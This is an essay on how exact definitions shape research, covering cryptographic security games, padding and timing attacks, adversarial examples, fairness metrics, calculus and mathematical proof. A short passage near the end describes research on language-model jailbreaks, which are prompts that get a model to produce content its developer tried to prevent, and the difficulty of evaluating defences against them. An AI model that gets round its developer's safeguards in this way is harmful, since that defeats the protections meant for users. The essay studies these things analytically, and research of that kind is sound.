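Shannon's eavesdropper has unlimited computing power. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed systems that only had to resist attackers with realistic computing power. Each person would publish one key, which anyone could use to encrypt messages to them, and keep a second key private for decrypting. No such system can have perfect secrecy, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could find the private key by trying every possibility.

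A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a way to do this, now called RSA. The recipient multiplies two secret primes to get $n$, and publishes $n$ and an exponent $e$. The sender turns a message $m$ into the remainder of $m^e$ on division by $n$. With the toy values $n = 33$ and $e = 3$, the message 4 becomes 31, because $4^3 = 64 = 33 + 31$. The recipient knows that $33 = 3 \times 11$ and can use these factors to find the exponent 7, which recovers the message because $31^7$ leaves remainder 4 on division by 33. A function like this, easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret, is called a trapdoor function.

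Diffie and Hellman announced a revolution in cryptography. Goldwasser recalls that people hoped at the time that someone would soon settle P versus NP and, in doing so, find ways to prove how much work it takes to break a code. Nobody did, so cryptographers had to find another way to justify their systems.

### What "hard to reverse" leaves out

Anyone designing a public-key system in 1980 would probably have called it secure if nobody could reverse the encryption. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then students at Berkeley, found a flaw in this definition while working on a card game.

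Robert Floyd asked whether two people could play a fair game of poker by telephone. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman proposed representing each card by a number $x$ and encrypting it as $x^k$ modulo a public prime, with a secret exponent $k$. Recovering $x$ from the encrypted card seems to be hard. But Richard Lipton pointed out that the encryption leaks information about the hidden cards. Decryption works only if $k$ is odd, and then $x^k$ is a square modulo the prime exactly when $x$ is. Anyone can test this quickly, so a player can learn which hidden cards are represented by squares.

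In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) compared trapdoor functions to a handkerchief over the face. The handkerchief hides a person's identity from strangers, but not from his mother, and everyone can still see his height and hair colour. Likewise, a trapdoor function can be hard to reverse for random numbers but easy for English sentences, which are far from random. It can also reveal parts of a message even when the whole message is hard to recover.

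RSA in its basic form has a more obvious weakness. Suppose an eavesdropper knows that a broker's message is either 4, for "buy", or 5, for "sell". She encrypts 4 herself with the public key and gets 31. If the broker's ciphertext is also 31, the message was "buy", and otherwise it was "sell". She does not need to reverse the encryption, so larger primes would not stop her. The attack works on every public-key system that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali concluded that encryption has to involve chance, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

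### Semantic security

Their full paper, Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, replaced "hard to reverse" with a much stronger condition called semantic security. Roughly, anything that an attacker can efficiently work out about a message from its ciphertext, she could also have worked out without it. In Goldwasser's later notation, for every efficient attacker $A$ there is an efficient algorithm $B$ such that

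$$\Pr[A(e, |m|, c) = h(m)] \le \Pr[B(e, |m|) = h(m)] + \mathrm{negl}(k).$$

Both algorithms receive the public key $e$ and the message length $|m|$, but only $A$ receives the ciphertext $c$. The function $h$ can represent any fact about the message, such as whether it contains the letter E. The security parameter $k$ sets the length of the keys, and $\mathrm{negl}(k)$ eventually falls below $1/k^d$ for every fixed $d$. The condition must hold for every $h$ and for every probability distribution of messages that an efficient algorithm can produce.

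This relaxes Shannon's definition in two ways: the attacker has limited time and may gain a negligible amount. Because both algorithms are given the length of the message, a cipher can be semantically secure and still reveal that length. This sometimes matters, as in 2007, when researchers identified the language of encrypted internet phone calls from the lengths of the data packets.

### The security game

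Semantic security is awkward to prove directly because it covers every fact about every distribution of messages. Goldwasser and Micali therefore gave a second definition, which cryptographers now usually present as a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the system:

1. The challenger generates a public key and a private key, and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker encrypts as many messages of her own as she has time for. She then chooses two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$, and sends them to the challenger.
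3. The challenger secretly tosses a fair coin to get $b = 0$ or $b = 1$, encrypts $m_b$, and sends back the ciphertext $c$.
4. The attacker does more computation and announces a guess $b'$.

She never sees the private key, the coin or the random choices made during encryption. Her advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = \left| \Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac12 \right|,$$

and the system is secure against chosen-plaintext attack if every polynomial-time attacker's advantage is negligible. The attacker picks the messages because a designer cannot foresee which pairs people will need to keep apart.

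An attacker can always win this game against any deterministic public-key system. She chooses 4 and 5, encrypts 4 herself, and guesses $b' = 0$ if the result equals $c$ and $b' = 1$ otherwise. Her advantage is therefore 1/2, the highest possible.

The two definitions are equivalent. If an attacker can win the game, then when a source sends $m_0$ or $m_1$ with equal probability, the ciphertext helps her guess which one it sent. This is a fact about the message, so the system is not semantically secure.

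For the other direction, suppose $A$ can learn some fact $h(m)$ from a ciphertext. Let $B$ encrypt a string of zeros as long as $m$ and run $A$ on the result. If $A$ does as well as before, $B$ has guessed $h(m)$ without seeing the real ciphertext. If $A$ does noticeably worse, its answers distinguish encryptions of some real message from encryptions of zeros, which is enough to win the game.

Goldwasser and Micali proved this second direction in 1984. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, compared their two definitions with a third by Andrew Yao and found all three essentially equivalent. As with the definitions of an algorithm, this agreement is limited evidence of good fit, because all three assumed an attacker who only listens.

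### A proof by reduction

Goldwasser and Micali also built a system that meets the definition if one problem in number theory is hard. With $n = 77 = 7 \times 11$, for example, the sender encrypts a 0 by picking a random $x$ that shares no factor with 77 and sending the remainder when $x^2$ is divided by 77. To encrypt a 1, she sends 77 minus that remainder. If $x = 10$, the ciphertext is 23 for a 0 and 54 for a 1.

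The recipient knows the factor 7 and checks whether the ciphertext is a square modulo 7, where the squares are 1, 2 and 4. The ciphertext 23 leaves remainder 2, which is a square, so it decrypts to 0. The ciphertext 54 leaves remainder 5, which is not a square, so it decrypts to 1. This version needs two primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4, as 7 and 11 do. For large $n$, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without the factors. Carl Friedrich Gauss discussed this problem in 1801.

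The security proof is a reduction, like those for NP-completeness. It shows how to turn any successful attacker into an algorithm for recognizing squares.

Suppose an attacker can distinguish encryptions of 000 from encryptions of 111. She answers 1 for 40% of the encryptions of 000 and for 70% of the encryptions of 111. We can get from 000 to 111 by changing one digit at a time, through 100 and 110. Her rate of answering 1 rises by 30 percentage points over these three steps, so it must rise by at least 10 points in one of them. We can find such a step by testing her on messages we encrypt ourselves. Suppose it is the step from 100 to 110, where her rate rises from 50% to 60%.

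Now we want to know whether a number $z$ is a square modulo $n$. We encrypt a 1 for the first digit and a 0 for the last, put $z$ in the middle, and show her the result. This is a proper encryption of 100 if $z$ is a square and of 110 if it is not. We guess that $z$ is not a square whenever she announces 1. Averaged over random numbers of both kinds, this guess is right 55% of the time.

If a guess is right 55% of the time, we can make it much more reliable by repeating it on random variants of $z$. Multiplying $z$ by a random square does not change which kind of number it is, and multiplying it by minus a random square always does. Either way, we get a fresh random number, and from its type we can work out the type of $z$. A majority vote over 1,000 such trials is right about 99.9% of the time, so a slight advantage over typical messages gives us an almost perfect method for every $z$ with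 that $n$. The argument works for messages of any length, though longer messages may need more trials.

Goldwasser points out that if a system is secure unless factoring is easy, then either its users have a secure system or mathematicians get a fast factoring algorithm, so someone gains either way. She describes such results as proofs of secure design. These proofs don't show that the underlying problem is hard for typical inputs, and even a proof that P differs from NP might not settle that.

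The assumption can fail. SIKE, an encryption system intended to resist quantum computers, had reached the fourth round of a US government selection process when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an algorithm for its underlying problem in 2022. They broke the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. The reduction in SIKE's security proof was still correct, but it no longer showed that the system was secure.

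The original scheme was also impractical. With a 2,048-bit $n$, it turns a 1,000-bit message into a ciphertext of about two million bits. Manuel Blum and Goldwasser soon found a much more efficient system.

### Attackers who can get messages decrypted

The attacker in the 1984 paper only taps the line. The scheme above fails against an attacker who can also get ciphertexts decrypted. If she intercepts 54, she can multiply it by 4, which is a square, to get 216, or 62 modulo 77, a different ciphertext for the same digit. If she tricks the recipient into decrypting 62 and revealing the answer, she learns the digit. She can also change messages without reading them, since subtracting a ciphertext from 77 turns an encrypted 0 into an encrypted 1.

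In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung strengthened the game by letting the attacker have ciphertexts of her choice decrypted before she receives $c$. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let her keep requesting decryptions after she receives $c$, for any ciphertext except $c$ itself. The formula for her advantage stays the same. Pavlovic (2014), in *Chasing diagrams in cryptography*, illustrates how demanding this is. An attacker could submit two long videos, receive the encryption of one, change a single digit of the ciphertext, and have the result decrypted, and this must not help her at all in working out which video was encrypted.

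This is less excessive than it may look. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that many web servers were doing something close to decrypting messages for strangers. In SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic, a browser chose a secret, added padding in a format called PKCS #1, and encrypted the result with the server's RSA key. The decrypted result had to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, and many servers sent a distinctive error message if it did not.

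An attacker who had recorded a ciphertext $c$ of a padded secret $m$ could pick a number $s$ and send the server $c \cdot s^e$ modulo $n$, which decrypts to $m \cdot s$ modulo $n$. Whenever the server did not return an error, the attacker learned that $m \cdot s$ modulo $n$ fell within a known narrow range, which ruled out most candidates for $m$. She could recover $m$ with roughly a million well-chosen queries and then read the recorded session.

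Developers changed their servers to respond the same way to good and bad padding, and later that year a new version of the PKCS #1 standard added a different padding method, OAEP. Cryptographers already knew exactly what a replacement had to withstand, because the definition was seven years older than the attack. But the definition had done little to change deployed systems before someone demonstrated the attack. Even then, some systems kept the old padding for compatibility, and in 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that versions of Bleichenbacher's attack still worked on sites including Facebook and PayPal.

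Chosen-ciphertext security is now the usual target for public-key encryption. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for quantum-resistant systems in 2016, it made this the goal for general-purpose encryption, and it published the first resulting standard in 2024. The new system relies on the difficulty of lattice problems instead of factoring. The institute could keep the same security definition despite this change because the definition does not depend on any particular hard problem.

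### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation

Semantic security compares what an attacker can do with a ciphertext to what he can do without it. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff used the same kind of comparison to define zero-knowledge proofs. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, an efficient algorithm without access to the secret could produce output that the verifier cannot tell apart from what he gets from the conversation. The verifier could have run that algorithm himself, so he learns nothing from the conversation except that the statement is true. The zero-knowledge paper took three years to be accepted for publication, according to Barak and colleagues.

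Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's proof that a network has a three-colouring shows how this works. The prover randomly swaps the three colours throughout her colouring and seals the colour of each point in an envelope. In practice, the envelopes are a form of encryption. The verifier chooses one edge, opens the envelopes at its two ends, and checks that the colours differ. He sees only two different random colours, which he could have made up himself.

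If the network has no valid colouring, at least one edge must fail the check, so in a network with 100 edges the verifier has at least a 1% chance of catching a cheating prover in each round. After 1,000 rounds, with the colours swapped afresh each time, her chance of going undetected is below one in 20,000.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also used zero-knowledge proofs to extend Yao's idea of secure multiparty computation, in which several people compute something from their private data without showing the data to one another. In an auction, for example, each bidder might learn only whether she won. They first designed a protocol that is safe if everyone follows the instructions, even if some participants try to learn more from the messages they receive. They then had each participant prove in zero knowledge, at every step, that she had followed the instructions, which also protects honest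 participants from those who try to cheat. In 2008 Danish farmers used a secure computation to trade contracts for growing sugar beet without revealing their bids.

### Differential privacy

Statisticians had a similar problem with published data. In 1977 Tore Dalenius suggested that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. This requirement is close to semantic security, but Cynthia Dwork showed in 2006 that no useful database can meet it. If a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who were not in the study. An encryption system can avoid this problem because an eavesdropper is not supposed to learn anything, whereas readers of a medical study are supposed to learn from it.

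Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith therefore changed the comparison. They asked how much difference it makes to the published result whether one particular person's data are included. A randomized procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

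A survey about drug use can achieve this with coins. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. A single answer reveals little about the person who gave it, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who use drugs. If 40% of people say "yes", about 30% use drugs, because $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times 0.3 = 0.4$.

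The attacker's advantage in encryption must be negligible, but $\varepsilon$ cannot be that small. We can turn any database into any other of the same size by changing one record at a time, as we went from 000 to 111 above, and each change alters the probabilities by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were much smaller than one divided by the number of people, the results would hardly depend on the data.

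Somebody therefore has to choose $\varepsilon$. For the population data used to draw voting districts after the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau chose a total $\varepsilon$ of 19.61, in a version of the definition that also allows a tiny chance of failure. The factor $e^{19.61}$ is over 300 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak, although the actual protection may be much better than this worst-case bound. The definition gave people an exact quantity to argue about, but it did not determine the right value.

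### The dispute over provable security

By the 2000s, designers routinely advertised their systems as "provably secure". In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to the security of real systems and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. Koblitz had himself applied mathematics to cryptography as one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography.

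OAEP gave the critics a good example. Before applying RSA, it mixes the message with random digits using two hash functions, which scramble their inputs in a fixed way. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994 with a security proof that treated the hash functions as perfectly random. Cryptographers widely believed that the proof covered chosen-ciphertext attacks in the full sense, for any trapdoor function that rearranges a set of numbers, as RSA does. In 2000 Victor Shoup noticed that the proof did not cover attackers who request decryptions after seeing $c$, and he gave evidence that no standard proof could do so for all such functions. Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues soon found a proof for RSA. The standard kept OAEP, which it had included for about two years without a valid proof of security against these attackers.

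Another complaint is that a correct proof can guarantee very little. In the example above, we had to run the attacker 1,000 times to recognize one square. Suppose a reduction turns an attack of $T$ steps into an algorithm of $2^{40} \times T$ steps, and the best known algorithm for the underlying problem takes $2^{80}$. Then the proof is consistent with an attack of $2^{40}$ steps, which a computer doing a billion steps per second would finish in 18 minutes. Definitions that refer only to sufficiently large $k$ hide this problem. Goldwasser acknowledges that these definitions need adapting before they are directly relevant to practice.

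Attackers can also do things that the game does not include. The usual way to compute $c^d$ with a secret exponent $d$ goes through the binary digits of $d$ and does an extra multiplication for each 1. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can work out $d$ by timing such computations. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh did this to a web server over a local network. In 2001 James Manger found that some implementations of OAEP revealed, through error messages or timing, the stage at which decryption had failed. This let an attacker decrypt a message with about 1,100 queries for a typical key of the time. The proof had assumed that all failures look the same, so these implementations were open to the kind of attack that had led to OAEP's adoption. Koblitz and Menezes (2011), in *Another Look at Security Definitions*, argue that even elegant definitions miss many types of attack, and that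 researchers have been surprisingly unsure which definitions are right.

The replies were heated. In a 2006 essay responding to an earlier version of the first paper, Goldreich said it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim. He accused Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding 25 years of research. When Koblitz repeated some of his criticism in a magazine for mathematicians in 2007, Goldreich, Wigderson and others sent letters of protest.

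The better argument for proofs is that they make mistakes easier to find. Shoup could find the gap in OAEP's security proof because there was a definite claim and a written argument to check. In 2011 Gilles Barthe and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof for OAEP. Researchers have also extended the definitions to cover attackers who learn something from a device's physical behaviour, starting with Micali and Leonid Reyzin in 2004. Pavlovic sees some truth in the worry that very complex proofs discourage experts from reading them closely and so hide errors, but he also thinks that formalization has consolidated the field and clarified its concepts.

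Much of the disagreement seems to be about what the word "provable" leads users to expect. Goldwasser's phrase "proofs of secure design" is a weaker claim, and neither timing attacks nor the break of SIKE contradicts it. Some of the most trusted parts of cryptography have no such proof. AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, does not rest on a reduction from any famous hard problem. People trust it because experts have been trying to break it since 1998 without finding a practical attack. Cryptographers then assume AES is secure and prove, under that assumption, that larger systems built from it are secure.

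## Precise statements that misled, and progress without them

Machine learning researchers use a version of the cryptographers' security game in which an attacker tries to fool a program that recognizes images. The rules are as exact as those in cryptography, but more than a decade of work has produced much less security.

### Small changes to images

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers soon settled on an exact version of the problem. The attacker receives an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and may add a change $\delta$, in which no entry is larger than a fixed number $\varepsilon$. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as choosing the network's parameters $\theta$ to achieve

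$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

where the loss $L$ is high when the network gives a wrong answer. The maximum is the attacker's best change to one image. The minimum is the developer's best choice of network, averaged over images. The most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Each consists of 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change every value by up to 8.

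A simple classifier shows why such small changes matter. Suppose it scales an image's 3,072 colour values to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either $0.01$ or $-0.01$, and adds up the results. An attacker who moves each value by 8/255, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the total by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail in the worst case.

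Computing the attacker's best change exactly is NP-hard in general, so researchers run an attack that searches for a good one and report how often it fails. An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is weak. Many defences only made the search harder, for example by hiding useful information about which direction to move in. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 proposed defences that three later papers had shown to be weaker than reported. Some papers reported better results against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, which is a sign of a bad test because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 more defences.

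The leaderboard RobustBench now runs the same set of strong attacks on every entry. It lists these results for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues' method | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best entry (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| A defence published at a major conference in 2020 | 93.8% | 0.3% |

The rise from 44% to 74% is real progress on the problem as stated, although the best network still fails on a quarter of the images, which people would classify correctly. These figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. For one small network on the list, a proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 32.2% under attack, and the attacks tried so far reduce it to 32.6%, so the true figure lies in between. That network classifies only 45% of unchanged images correctly.

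Gilmer and colleagues objected mainly to the rules. Papers in this literature often describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car ignores it. Such an attacker has no reason to be subtle, and could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes to an image they had not chosen, and found no convincing example. Spammers design their images from scratch, and people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture, which their viewers don't mind. The distance measure also poorly reflects what people see. A person wouldn't notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift can change many colour values by far more than 8.

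Designers of encryption had tended to err on the side of giving the attacker in their security definitions powers that seemed excessive. Assuming too strong an attacker may make a system slower than necessary, but assuming too weak an attacker can leave people exposed even when their system meets the definition.

One defence of the rules is that resisting small changes is necessary for resisting larger ones, even if it is not enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide, also gives a reason unrelated to security, which is that these tests measure an astonishingly large gap between human and machine vision. Both points are fair, but defended networks tend to be less accurate on unchanged images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 with undefended ones on such images. On average, the defended networks were 12 percentage points less accurate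 than the best undefended network, and 7.6 points less accurate than an undefended network of the same or a similar design. In a self-driving car that rarely faces subtle attacks, this loss of accuracy could outweigh the benefit of robustness.

Researchers have since turned to language models, where they study "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to produce content its developer tried to prevent. Nobody has an equally exact statement of this problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Researchers have no formal definition of "harmful" content and no natural limit on which prompts to allow. They often use another language model to judge the output, so a defence that filters text much as the judge does can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses. Human experts still find better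 attacks than automated searches do, so the worst case is hard to estimate.

The meaning of "unlearning" changed in the same way. It used to mean producing a network indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular piece of data, and exact methods for this exist. Now researchers want to remove a model's knowledge of how to make bioweapons while keeping its knowledge of virology, and no one can precisely define the boundary between the two.

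Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field has finally turned from toy problems to real ones. They accept that showing a real system to be vulnerable is useful even when the harm is hard to measure. For scientific understanding, though, they recommend exact sub-problems like the one about small changes, and argue that researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving vaguer ones. Even if so, solving an exact sub-problem may not help with the larger problem, as Razborov's work on circuits showed.

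### Three definitions of fairness

The small-changes problem had one definition with poor fit. With fairness, people had several definitions that each seemed to fit.

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica correctly reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same proportion of the people who received it in each group reoffended.

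Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they were bound to conflict. For each group, let $p$ be the base rate, the proportion of people who reoffend. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the proportion of people labelled high risk who reoffend. The false positive rate FPR is the proportion of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, and the false negative rate FNR is the proportion of reoffenders labelled low risk. Correct high-risk labels then make up a share $p(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of the group, and mistaken ones a share $(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$. The ratio of mistaken to correct labels is also $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$, so

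$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot (1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and the same FNR, their false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a program that never labels a non-reoffender high risk. Here is an example with 100 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
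| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| PPV | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| FNR | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| FPR | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as one in group B. We could equalize the false positive rates by labelling 12 more non-reoffenders in group B as high risk, but the label would then be right only half the time in that group. Or we could keep PPV at 80% and lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but the program would then have to miss 80% of the reoffenders in group A, compared with 20% in group B.

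In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, the identity implies that the false positive rate for black defendants would be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller proportion of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

If a high-risk label adds a year in prison, these differences mean that non-reoffenders in group A of the example serve on average 55 days longer than those in group B. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and that a tool can meet a statistical criterion and still harm groups unequally.

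The rival definitions of an algorithm turned out to agree, but these definitions of fairness conflict, which suggests that people use the word "fair" for several ideas. The mathematics helped by showing that no cleverer program could satisfy everyone and that somebody has to choose who bears the errors. Anyone who took one of these definitions to be the meaning of fairness would have made that choice without noticing.

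### Progress before definitions

Calculus is the best-known case of a subject that did well without exact foundations. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed it in the 1660s and 1670s. To find how fast $x^2$ grows, Newton would increase $x$ by a tiny amount $o$ and compute

$$\frac{(x+o)^2 - x^2}{o} = 2x + o.$$

Newton then dropped the $o$ to get $2x$. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that Newton had treated $o$ as nonzero when he divided by it and as zero when he dropped it. Mathematicians had no fully satisfactory answer until Augustin-Louis Cauchy based calculus on limits in 1821 and Karl Weierstrass later made the definition exact.

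In the meantime they used it with great success. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut predicted when Halley's comet would next be closest to the sun, and was wrong by only about a month. Leonhard Euler found that $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots$ adds up to $\pi^2/6$ by treating the sine function as if it were a polynomial with infinitely many factors. He could not justify this step, but the result matched the value he had already calculated to several decimal places.

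Artificial intelligence is a more recent example. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name did not try to define intelligence, and that one later survey collected some 70 definitions. Older machine learning methods often came with theorems about when they would work. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, overtook them mainly through experiment. In the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognizing photographs, a deep network entered by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry, a result no theory had predicted.

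Deep learning still relied on some precise statements. The ImageNet contest had exact rules, and a network in training has an exact quantity to minimize. But researchers had no definition of what they ultimately wanted, and Nguyen thinks this caused problems. Each research programme judged progress by its own standards, and people stopped counting an ability as intelligence once a machine had it. Researchers have also often had to revise their conclusions about which method is best after someone changed the experimental settings.

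### Lakatos and Euler's formula

Where do definitions come from, if people can manage without them for so long? In *Proofs and Refutations*, first published as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that mathematicians often arrive at them by trying to prove something and running into counterexamples. His main example was Euler's claim that a polyhedron with $V$ corners, $E$ edges and $F$ faces satisfies

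$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube, for instance, gives $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. Cauchy gave a proof in the early nineteenth century:

1. Remove one face and stretch the remaining surface flat. $F$ has fallen by one, so it is enough to show that $V-E+F=1$ for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so $V-E+F$ stays the same.
3. Remove triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. $V-E+F$ again stays the same, and the last triangle gives $3-3+1=1$.

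Mathematicians then found solids for which the formula fails. A square picture frame gives $16-32+16=0$. A cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top face gives $16-24+11=3$.

One response was to say that the counterexamples were not really polyhedra, which Lakatos called "monster-barring". Another was to retreat to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This was safe but excluded many solids that do satisfy the formula. Lakatos preferred to look for the step of the proof that each counterexample breaks. The picture frame breaks step 1, because it can't be stretched flat even with one face removed. The double cube breaks step 2, because the visible part of the large cube's top is a ring, and a line from the ring's inner boundary to its outer boundary adds an edge without creating a new face.

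The theorem therefore needs two conditions: the surface must flatten after a face is removed, and no face may be a ring. Hardly anyone would have thought of these before attempting the proof. Topologists later defined $V-E+F$ as the Euler characteristic of a surface, and the picture frame, at first a counterexample, became a standard example. The characteristic is 2 for any surface shaped like a ball and 0 for any shaped like a ring, as the picture frame is.

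Lakatos found the same pattern in calculus. Cauchy claimed in 1821 that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite total at every point, the total is continuous too. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that

$$\sin x - \tfrac12 \sin 2x + \tfrac13 \sin 3x - \dots$$

equals $x/2$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ but drops suddenly to 0 at $\pi$. In 1847 Philipp Seidel looked for the step in Cauchy's proof that failed here, and found the missing condition that we now call uniform convergence.

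Two case studies can't show how common this is. Lakatos also told the story of Euler's formula as a classroom discussion, with the real history in footnotes, which makes the sequence look tidier than it was. But the examples show that research can begin without an exact definition and produce one later.

### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

Thirty years later, mathematicians argued about how much unproved work their field could tolerate. Physicists such as Edward Witten had been making striking mathematical claims without proofs, and some mathematicians had begun to work in the same style. In 1993, Jaffe and Quinn warned in *Theoretical mathematics* that speculation goes astray without proof, which they thought does for mathematics what experiment does for physics.

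Jaffe and Quinn praised conjectures such as Weil's and the Riemann hypothesis, but objected when people presented speculation as established fact. The Italian school of algebraic geometry, they wrote, collapsed after a generation of brilliant but unreliable work. Poincaré founded algebraic topology in 1895 with a paper in which he claimed far more than he proved, and fifteen or twenty years passed before the subject really developed. Jaffe and Quinn attributed much of this to how mathematicians assign credit. A mathematician who proves a conjecture becomes known for it, while one who fills in the details of somebody else's "theorem" gets very little credit. They wanted authors to label speculative work clearly and leave a major share of the credit for whoever proves it.

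Jaffe and Quinn gave William Thurston as one example. He had conjectured that every three-dimensional space of a certain broad kind splits into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. He had proved this for a large class of spaces but never published the full proof. Jaffe and Quinn wrote that for many researchers his claim had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the real measure of success in mathematics is whether people come to understand it better. He objected that the popular view, in which mathematicians start from definitions, state theorems and prove them, leaves out where the questions come from. He listed several ways to think of a derivative, including as a slope, a speed and the best straight-line approximation near a point. The definition by limits was only one of these, and he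 thought the differences between the others start to disappear when someone translates them into formal language.

Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, and quickly proved and published the main theorems. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He did not think the interesting questions had run out. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he instead spent his time explaining his way of thinking. He sent notes to about 1,200 people and held back some theorems so that others could prove them, and that field flourished.

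This is close to an experiment, since the same person tried both approaches, but the subjects differed and we have only his account. *Mathematical Illustration*, a 2026 paper, adds that people who cite the essay often forget that Thurston was defending his own work.

In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn said that Thurston was too gifted to generalize from his own experience, and that most mathematicians depend on a reliable literature. Thurston had mentioned Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's last theorem, which experts believed long before anyone had checked the details. Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that in December 1993 those details were still inconclusive. They were right that the theorem was not yet proved, because Wiles's proof contained a serious gap. He and Richard Taylor repaired it the following autumn, confirming that the experts were right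 about the theorem.

Thurston's conjecture also turned out to be true. Perelman proved all of it in the same papers as the Poincaré conjecture, which is a special case. As Thurston had expected, the proof did not extend his own partial proof. Thurston had reached the conjecture by the kind of intuition that Jaffe and Quinn distrusted, but it gave mathematicians an exact goal for twenty years.

### Cause and selection

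If Lakatos was right, a field often has an exact definition because people already understand the subject fairly well. Cauchy could choose a good definition of a limit because 150 years of calculations had shown what it needed to do. Cryptographers likewise revised their security definitions after studying attacks that the old ones left out. Fields with exact definitions might therefore progress faster simply because people already understand them better.

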